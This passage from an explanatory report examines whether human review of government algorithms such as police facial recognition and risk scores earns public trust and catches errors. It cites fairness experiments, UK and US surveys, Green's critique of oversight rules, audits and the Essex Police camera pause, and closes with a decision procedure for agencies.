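Acceptance of the technology hardly changed, but trust in the police to use it responsibly fell by about 8 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the surveys covered different areas, with the first including the whole UK and the second only England and Wales. In 2026, at least a quarter of people were comfortable with watchlist searches but did not say they trusted the police to use the technology responsibly.

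A government can easily overlook these people. When the foreword to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* discusses public trust, it says "there is support for the police to use the technology," given the necessary safeguards. Such support is evidence of acceptance, which the Reading researchers found to be much higher than trust.

Agencies care about trust partly because it affects what people do. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) cites research linking trust to whether people use public services and follow public policies. Research on "procedural justice," much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, has found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. In his studies, even people who lost their case were more willing to comply if they thought the process was fair. Later researchers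 have questioned how strong this effect is, because people who disagree with a court's decision also tend to see the court as less legitimate.

### Adding a human to the procedure

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read and rate a short invented case. Researchers randomly vary one detail, such as who made the decision, so any difference in average ratings should come from that detail.

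In an early online experiment of this kind, published in 2021, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo found that people initially trusted an AI system more if they were told that humans were "still in the decision loop." The experiment measured trust before people had seen how the system performed, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, studied legitimacy, which is close to willingness to comply. Each participant rated 30 short descriptions of government decisions, from fixing potholes to granting parole. The descriptions varied in data source, error rate and kind of oversight. Having a human in the loop made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, especially in important matters such as parole, policing and health care. This was true even for decisions described as likely to result in significant errors.

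*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) shows more clearly how much difference a human makes to perceived fairness, using two American experiments. In the larger one, 5,086 people read about either a judge or an algorithm denying bail to a man arrested with four pounds of marijuana in his car. The text described both as able to predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether he would flee or commit another offense. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.58 points less fair than the judge's. The smaller experiment, with 1,710 people, also covered a prison sentence and a dispute over a camera refund, and found a gap of 0.47 points.

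These experiments compared a human with a machine, but most agencies use both. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans to rate procedures for predicting where violent crime would happen, admitting students to a school, and placing refugees. In one version, an official always did a full analysis and also looked at the algorithm's. In another, the official usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes did a separate analysis.

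| Procedure | Average fairness, all three cases | Fairness, policing only |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 |
| Algorithm, and a human who always does a separate analysis | 5.20 | 5.02 |
| Algorithm, and a human who sometimes does a separate analysis | 4.84 | 4.74 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 |

People preferred the thorough combination, partly because they expected it to be more accurate. They rated the looser combination about the same as a human alone. In policing, they rated an officer alone no higher than the algorithm alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest this may reflect lower trust in the police after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. If people distrust the reviewing officials, adding one may not reassure them much. The participants were paid online workers, 63 percent of them men, so the exact scores may not hold for the whole country.

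In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found that adding a human judge eliminated the human–AI gap in perceived fairness, even when the judge's review was minimal. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use public trust as a test of review. The two experiments had 7,651 participants and covered sentencing, bail and arbitration. In some versions, a human judge saw an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. The judge's review was either brief or thorough, according to a notice of a talk about the work in the Dutch law journal NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

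The two studies seem to disagree about whether people notice how thorough a review is. Participants in the 2023 study may have noticed because the official sometimes did no separate analysis, whereas the judge in the 2026 study always reviewed the case, if only briefly. If that explanation is right, people object when there is no review but accept a hasty one, so an agency could cut its review time from ten minutes to one without the public rating it as less fair.

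It is also unclear why people rate algorithms lower than humans. In the 2022 experiments, the gap seemed to come mostly from believing that a human judge was more accurate and thorough, and less from feeling that only a human could understand John Smith. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, however, found that beliefs about accuracy did not explain the dislike of fully automated decisions. If accuracy is the main concern, an agency could win people over by publishing good test results, but otherwise better results may not help much.

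### Hearings and reasons

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also tested whether an algorithm could make up the difference in other ways. In some versions, John Smith got a hearing. When the algorithm decided the case, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. In some versions, the decision followed a flowchart that anyone could understand and repeat.

In the larger experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable method raised them by 0.30. Together, these roughly offset the 0.58 points people took off for the algorithm, so an algorithm with both should seem about as fair as a judge with neither. But both features helped human judges about as much as they helped algorithms, so a judge with both would still seem considerably fairer than an algorithm with both.

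The relevant comparison depends on what the human currently does. The bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied typically asked the defendant nothing. A defendant facing such a judge might reasonably prefer a system that let him explain why he missed court, if it could use his explanation. The experiment simply told participants that the algorithm could do so. About one in five participants also misremembered whether there had been a hearing, so the effect may have been larger among those who took in that detail.

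Written reasons did more to narrow the fairness gap between human and automated decisions. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024, published version 2026), Henning and Langenbach showed 4,250 people in Germany three official refusals: of an asylum seeker's request to move, a daycare place and a university place. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. The letters gave no reasons, general reasons or reasons specific to the case.

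Giving an individual reason for a refusal raised fairness ratings more than having a person sign the letter. When the letter gave no reasons or only general ones, people rated the human decision at least 0.47 points fairer than the automated one. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points when the letter gave individual reasons. In the study's statistical model, an automated refusal with an individual reason scored roughly 0.6 points higher than a signed refusal with no reason.

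The daycare letter is the closest to a housing decision, because families were competing for limited places. It told the mother that the daycare centers she had listed currently had no places. This reduced the gap from 0.63 points to 0.26 but did not close it. In the other two cases, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the 2026 court experiments, even a brief human review closed the gap more completely than a hearing or reasons did in other studies. These results come from different countries, though, and ratings are only one way to judge these measures. The mother can check the reason she was given and, if the agency overlooked a fourth center she listed, point this out. She couldn't check anything if she knew only that an official had looked at her file for a minute.

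Fairness ratings can also rise when an explanation is uninformative. In some of the German letters, the only explanation was that the decision followed the applicable regulations, yet this raised fairness ratings by about 0.4 points for human decisions and 0.3 for automated ones. However, Martin and Waldman (2022) found in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* that notices and impact statements generally did not make companies' algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate.

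### Who supports police facial recognition

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, published in December 2025, covered England and Wales. According to POST, 64 percent of people supported police use of the technology and 11 percent opposed it. The Home Office (2025) says in its summary that people found it more acceptable for investigating serious crimes and in higher-risk places. Their concerns included privacy, misuse and false identification.

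POST says independent research, including work by King's College London and the Alan Turing Institute, produced similar results. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* surveyed more than 2,000 adults in June 2025 with Liberty, a civil liberties organization that has opposed the technology. The majority the government found was therefore probably not just the result of favorably worded questions.

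In late 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 46 percent of U.S. adults thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, and 27 percent thought it would be bad. Americans may be more skeptical than the British, but Pew asked a different question, four years before the British survey.

National averages hide the views of the people police are most likely to stop. The Home Office surveys found widespread concern among minority groups, who were more likely to avoid places with live facial recognition, including town centers, according to *The Times* (2025), the campaign group Big Brother Watch's summary of a newspaper report. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute's 2025 survey also found that more than half of Black and Asian people were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with about four in ten people overall.

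A national survey can miss a large loss of support within a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group makes up a tenth of the population, and that 40 percent of the group and 67 percent of everyone else support the technology. National support is then 64 percent. If the group's support halves to 20 percent, the national figure falls by only two points, about as much as it might move by chance in a survey of 2,000 people. This could be the group with the most false matches, as Black women were in the laboratory test of the national police database.

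Groups that distrust the police, however, don't always prefer a human. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested their city's police force had too few Black officers. In their own study, Black participants gave higher fairness ratings than other participants, partly because they expected the procedures to be more accurate. But in the 2026 court experiments, human review closed the fairness gap completely for white and conservative participants and only partly for Black liberals. An agency therefore has to ask each group about the reviewer it plans to use.

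### Trust that the review does not deserve

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing," in which a review that exists mainly on paper makes a flawed system look legitimate. If the public can't distinguish a brief review from a careful one, an agency can gain trust by promising review even if it doesn't review cases carefully. This can harm people who believe the promise, such as a tenant who doesn't appeal an error in her score because she thinks a caseworker has checked it.

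In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that human oversight under the EU's AI Act is meant to build trust by reducing risks. The experiments suggest that oversight can build trust without reducing risk.

Defenders of human review reply that it also gives people someone to hold responsible. Imai (2024), one of the researchers on the Dane County trial, notes that society may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable." A defendant can ask a judge for reasons, appeal the ruling and, in some places, vote the judge out, whether or not the judge is more accurate than the software.

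This kind of responsibility is valuable only if it falls on someone who could have prevented the mistake. That person may be the manager who set the workload rather than the clerk who had 18 seconds for the case.

Bran Knowles, a data scientist at Lancaster University, argues in *Research explores promoting public trust in AI* (2021) that members of the public can't judge whether a particular AI system deserves trust and shouldn't have to. She says they need to know that someone with the right skills is examining it and can impose sanctions if it causes harm or is likely to. An inspector or regulator fits this description better than a reviewer, who usually sees one case at a time and can't punish anyone. The planned British watchdog for police facial recognition, which could go to court, would come closer to what Knowles describes.

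### After a failure becomes public

There is little direct evidence on how trust changes when people learn that a reviewer made a mistake or skipped a check. Waldman and Martin found that errors reduced perceived legitimacy more when humans made them than when algorithms did. They suggest that people may still generally trust technology. If so, an agency that promises human review could gain more trust at first and lose more later. But their participants read about error rates in invented decisions, and people might react differently to learning that a real agency broke its promise.

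Britain came close to providing a real test, but the respondents behind the 64 percent figure did not know about the bias in the national database's software when they answered. The public learned of it only in December 2025, when the government published the laboratory's report alongside its survey of public attitudes.

The University of Reading's survey took place a month later, and trust in the police to use the technology responsibly was lower than in 2020. The bias report could have contributed, but so could anything else that affected the police's reputation in those years. If the Home Office had repeated its own survey in January 2026, it could have estimated the report's effect much better.

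The reaction of Britain's police and crime commissioners suggests that concealing failures damages trust separately from the failures themselves. In a statement from their association (APCC, 2025), they complained that the failures "were not shared with those communities affected," although they had been known for some time. They said trust would require independent testing before use, continuing oversight, and accountability when things go wrong. These are the opinions of officials who oversee the police, and they had no survey showing how much trust the police had lost.

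New York could still run a similar test after the inspector general's November 2026 report on the police department's facial recognition searches. A survey now would show how much people trust the department, but it couldn't show how much news of the report changed that trust without an earlier survey that asked the same questions.

### How an agency can measure trust

The agency should start with people it has made decisions about, including those it stopped, jailed or refused a home. A survey of the general public mostly reaches people who have never had a risk score or set off a camera alert. It should ask separate questions about the four things that surveys mix up, and compare the answers with what people do. For a housing agency, these might be:

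| What to measure | Question | Behavior to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agency | Would you rely on this agency to treat you fairly next time? | Coming back for help, sharing personal information |
| Acceptance of the system | Should the agency use a score to help rank applicants? | Agreeing to an assessment |
| Fairness of the decision | Did the agency decide your case fairly? | Complaints and appeals |
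| Willingness to comply | Would you accept this decision even if you disagreed with it? | Following the decision without enforcement |

People's behavior needs careful interpretation. For example, few appeals may mean that applicants are satisfied, don't know how to appeal, or have given up.

People who got a home will think better of the process than people who didn't. The agency should therefore survey applicants before and after it introduces or changes the review, and compare those who had the same result. It should also ask the same questions in a similar city that made no such change. If trust rises by 5 points in both cities, the change probably isn't the reason.

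The survey also has to describe the review as it actually works. With invented numbers, a useful description would be, "A worker sees every score, usually spends one minute on it, and catches about 40 of every 100 errors." "A trained professional checks every score" may be literally true of the same review, but it omits the time spent and the share of errors caught. The agency can get these figures from its own records and test cases.

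The agency could show half the participants, chosen at random, its usual public promise about human review and the other half a true description of how the review works. Suppose the promise gets an average trust rating of 5.2 out of 7 and the description gets 4.4. The difference of 0.8 points is trust that depends on people not knowing how the review works. If the ratings are the same, the agency should check whether participants remember what they read before it concludes that they are happy with a one-minute review. It should also give everyone the true description afterward.

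If ratings vary as much as they did in the American bail experiment, the agency would need about 550 readers for each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. To compare groups, it would need about 550 people from each group for each version. Most housing agencies would have to pool their surveys with those of other agencies or settle for detecting larger differences.

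An independent organization should ask the questions and keep the answers anonymous, because people waiting for housing have a reason to tell the agency that they trust it. Interviewers also need to reach people who have no phone or can't read well, as Kuo and colleagues did with their comic strips. The agency should keep the questions and results so that it can repeat the survey whenever it publishes an error or a failed audit.

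## Deciding whether human review is enough

An agency that has measured how well its reviewers catch errors still has to decide whether they catch enough to justify using the system. Catching 40 of every 100 errors may be good enough for parking fines, but hardly for arrests.

### Green's argument

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that governments rely on human review too readily. Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran the experiment in which volunteers used risk scores differently for Black and white defendants.

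He starts with 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. Ten of the 14 concern American risk tools for courts and child welfare. The makers and users of these tools often answered criticism by citing human oversight. Allegheny County, for example, expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" from its child-welfare score because workers were willing to use their discretion.

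Green's second premise is that people can't do what these documents require. A ban on solely automated decisions doesn't affect most of the disputed systems, because an official already makes the final decision. Discretion often makes matters worse, as when judges override recommendations to release people or police believe false matches. Green thinks requiring "meaningful" review doesn't solve this. Judges already have the power to disagree, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Agencies also tend to buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then expect the same staff to spot its mistakes.

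Green concludes that a rule requiring human review makes a faulty system easier to adopt, because the rule seems to answer objections to the system. His main example is the Wisconsin ruling that upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the risk score. Green points out that a risk score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that influence is what worried the court.

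The second premise is too strong. Green himself mentions the Allegheny hotline staff who overrode many wrong scores, and in Dane County the commissioner's own decisions were at least as good as the score's. But his conclusion needs only the weaker claim that review should be tested before anyone assumes it works. The evidence for that claim is very good, because results differ so much between offices.

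The last step has less evidence to support it. Green shows that officials use human review to defend their systems, but not that they would have dropped the systems without this defense. It is plausible that they would have, given the experiments in which even a brief review by a judge made an algorithm's decision seem fair.

His deepest objection would stand even if officers caught every false match. Police could still scan the face of everyone who walks down a street, and critics would find it harder to object.

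### Who takes the blame

After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed its users. The police chief agreed. "[I]t wasn't facial recognition that failed," he said, according to Green. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, so his department had chosen to rely almost entirely on its detectives to prevent wrongful arrests.

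In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone," the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car.

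The idea applies very well to a clerk with 18 seconds per case. It applies less well to the Detroit detectives, because they had more than a year between the theft and the arrest and chose to show the lineup to someone who had not seen the crime. Green would not excuse such people entirely, but would judge them by whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job. The chief is responsible for the separate decision to use such an unreliable system at all, and disciplining a detective doesn't settle whether that decision was right.

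### Evidence first, then public approval

Green wants an agency to publish a written case for each important system before using it. He doesn't want to remove reviewers and let the software decide, or to reject all algorithms. The agency first asks whether the use crosses a "red line." Green thinks police facial recognition does, however accurate it is. If the use doesn't cross a red line, whether to use the system depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. A trustworthy system has passed rigorous tests, and outsiders can inspect its code and data.

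| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy system | The system decides, mostly or entirely | A human decides, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Less trustworthy system | A human decides, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit | A human decides alone |

Checking a license plate against a list belongs on the left, while sentencing belongs on the right because a judge has to weigh blame and mercy as well as risk.

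Where people and software will work together, the agency must also show that people can do the review. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, then experiments with the officials who will do the job, and monitoring after launch. None of the policies he surveyed required such tests in advance.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the city council's permission to use surveillance technology since 2018. The council decides after a public report and an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, he proposes "notice and comment," in which an agency publishes a plan, takes comments and explains how it responded. This is much weaker because the agency still makes the decision.

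### Cost, delay and the human alternative

How much work the evidence takes depends on what an agency has to prove. Testing reviewers on 300 planted errors, at six minutes each, takes 30 hours of their time and would measure an 80 percent catch rate to within about 5 percentage points. Preparing the cases takes longer, but most agencies could manage it. Proving that review leads to less crime is harder, as Dane County's long trial showed. A sensible rule would require every agency to test its reviewers' catch rate and leave studies of crime to groups of agencies that can pool their cases.

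Delaying a good system can also harm people, if it would have caught an attacker sooner. Gikay (2026), in a response to the Home Office's consultation on facial recognition, warns that "unjustifiable red tape" could make the technology ineffective. He wants rules based on evidence from real use, not on untested academic theories. A laboratory can't reproduce a crowded street, which is a reason to approve a small trial with an end date that would produce the evidence he wants.

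The public bodies that are supposed to reject unsuitable AI systems may be weak. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that New York City had only partially carried out the state comptroller's 2023 recommendations on government AI. In Britain, the former biometrics commissioner Fraser Sampson thinks the current law on police facial recognition is so flexible that it undermines certainty, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. A strong council can also fail by approving a system that most voters like but that mainly harms a minority, so its vote can't replace a test of error rates by group.

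The most serious objection is that human decisions may be worse than the software's. In the table, Green treats a human decision as the safe default, but most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than their tool. Those judges could see the tool's advice, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without it. An agency that requires evidence that new software works, but doesn't evaluate its current staff, may protect a bad status quo, so it should test both in the same way. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still change the status quo by limiting its officials' discretion with ordinary rules.

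### Bail judges before an election

Green's second stage relies on the public to keep agencies careful. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested whether public attention makes judges use an algorithm better by studying bail judges in competitive partisan elections, when they could lose their jobs over a controversial release.

Judges seeking reelection became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterward. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, although it should have fallen if the extra people in jail had been the ones most likely to cause trouble.

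This is probably because voters punish judges for lenient mistakes but not for harsh ones. Such attention makes decisions harsher but no better. A council that reads estimates of both kinds of error might have a better influence, though the study didn't test that.

### What an outside audit can find

A reviewer can't tell from one case whether a police force trains its staff, keeps photos for too long or has ever tested its software. Britain's ICO examined these questions at five forces in England and Wales and published its conclusions in August 2026. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that the ICO made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Compliance was "inconsistent overall." Among other things, forces needed to make sure that the images they searched came from appropriate sources, which an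 analyst who is given a picture may not be able to know.

A good audit result can mislead because it covers only what the auditor examined. The ICO gave Essex Police a "reasonable" grade for data protection in its use of live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update, although the force had already stopped using its cameras because of possible bias. After its first police audit, which covered South Wales and Gwent, the ICO (2025) warned that the result did not give other forces a "green light."

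Audits also come late. Leicestershire Police began testing searches of stored images in 2015, about a decade before the ICO audited them. The ICO planned to publish its overall findings in spring 2026, according to Computer Weekly, but they came out in August. By then, a growing number of forces with no experience of using live facial recognition in public were introducing it, the ICO's deputy commissioner said in an article quoted by Infosecurity Magazine.

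Academics can ask broader questions. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge, covers ethics as well as law. But the Centre applied it to the South Wales and London police trials three years after they ended.

### Disclosure and appeals

New York's POST Act requires the city's police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. NYPD lists ten subjects a policy must cover, including what the technology can do, who outside the department can get the data, and whether the policy might affect some groups more than others. The police must post a draft policy at least 90 days before using a new technology. Comments on the drafts can have some effect. After the first round in 2021, the department described its technologies more fully and clarified when officers need a court's permission.

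The council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, can refuse, but New Yorkers can only comment. New York's law does reveal uses that outsiders might never have heard of, and it gives inspectors a written policy to compare with practice. That is how the city's inspector general could say that required reviews had not taken place. But a policy doesn't show how often the software or the reviewers are wrong.

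An appeal lets the affected person supply facts, such as Angela Lipps's bank records or Mary Louis's rent history. To do this, people need to know that a system was involved and get a reason specific enough to answer. A tenant can't do that if she is told only that her score was too low, but if she is told that the records show an eviction in 2019, she can reply that it was someone else with the same name.

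Green expects little from appeals because they put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency wrongly refuses housing to 100 people, 20 of them appeal, and 15 win. The other 85 still have no home. The agency can help more of them if it looks for the causes of the 15 wrongful refusals. If ten came from the same faulty database, it can correct the database and reopen every case that used it, including those of people who never appealed. An appeal doesn't help someone whom police have already held at gunpoint, or an applicant who never learns that she slipped from place 20 to place 21.

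### How Essex Police stopped its cameras

Essex Police used live facial recognition 77 times, most recently on August 26, 2025. It had commissioned two academic studies of the system. One found possible bias, the other found no statistically significant bias, and the force decided to pause its use of the system.

In a University of Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past police cameras in Chelmsford. The facial recognition system recognized only about half of those on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that it recognized Black participants significantly more often than others. False alerts were very rare, but four of the six people it misidentified were Black, while a quarter of all participants were. By chance alone, at least four of the six would be Black only about 4 percent of the time, though six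 people is a very small sample.

Officers checking alerts could not have found the main problem, which is that the system unfairly misses wanted white men more often than wanted Black men. An officer should accept a correct alert about a wanted Black man, and has nothing to review when the system misses a wanted white man. Only a test with people whose identities were already known revealed the difference.

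Essex deserves credit for stopping when the evidence was mixed, but the public found out about the pause only when the ICO published its audit in March 2026, almost seven months after the last deployment. Big Brother Watch (2026) says the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people by the time of the pause, and that it had warned the force about accuracy almost a year before the announcement. In March, after more work with the vendor and another academic assessment, the force said it was confident that it could start again, so the organization that wanted to use the cameras also judged whether they were ready.

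Stopping is easier if an agency can still work without the system, which many communities that relied on the VI-SPDAT housing questionnaire could not.

### A procedure for deciding

An agency could decide whether human review is enough by answering the following questions in order. A senior official with the power to cancel the system should sign the answers, so that a reviewer doesn't take the blame for a bad choice.

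1. Would this be an acceptable way to decide even if the system never made a mistake? If not, the agency should not use it. An elected body should answer this for anything that can lead to an arrest, a jail term or the loss of a home.
2. Do officials with the system do better than officials without it? The agency should test both on similar cases, at the speed at which staff will really work, and leave the system out if it doesn't help. It should also test the system alone. If that does best, the decision needs little discretion and the law allows it, the staff's time may be better spent on appeals.
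3. Can reviewers catch the serious errors in time? The agency can rely mainly on review if they have information the system lacks, perform well for every group, and can act before anyone gets hurt. If the harm would come first, as with armed police responding to a false gun alert, the agency should not act on the system's output until someone has verified it. If there is no time for that, it should not use the system.
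4. Which errors can't reviewers see? The agency needs tests with known subjects to find missed suspects, outside audits to find skipped reviews and bad records, and appeals to find facts missing from the file. It should count any error that none of these would find as uncorrected.
5. What result would make the agency stop? It should publish the answer before it starts, and someone outside the unit that uses the system should approve any restart.

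In another example with invented numbers, a housing agency handles 1,000 applications a month. Officials working without software get 70 wrong. The software alone gets 80 wrong, but reviewers correct 40 of those errors and introduce 20 new ones, which leaves 60. The software with human review is slightly more accurate than the officials alone, so the agency can use it if the errors don't fall mainly on one group.

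Then two reviewers leave and the others have to hurry. They now correct only 20 of the software's 80 errors and still change 20 correct results to wrong ones, so 80 applications are decided wrongly, more than if the agency had never bought the software. Reviewers have to correct 30 errors for the agency to do as well with the software as without it, and the agency should have recorded that number in advance as the point below which it would stop using the software this way. A better appeals process wouldn't change the comparison much, because applicants could also appeal decisions that officials made on their own. The agency has to hire more reviewers or go back to deciding without the software.
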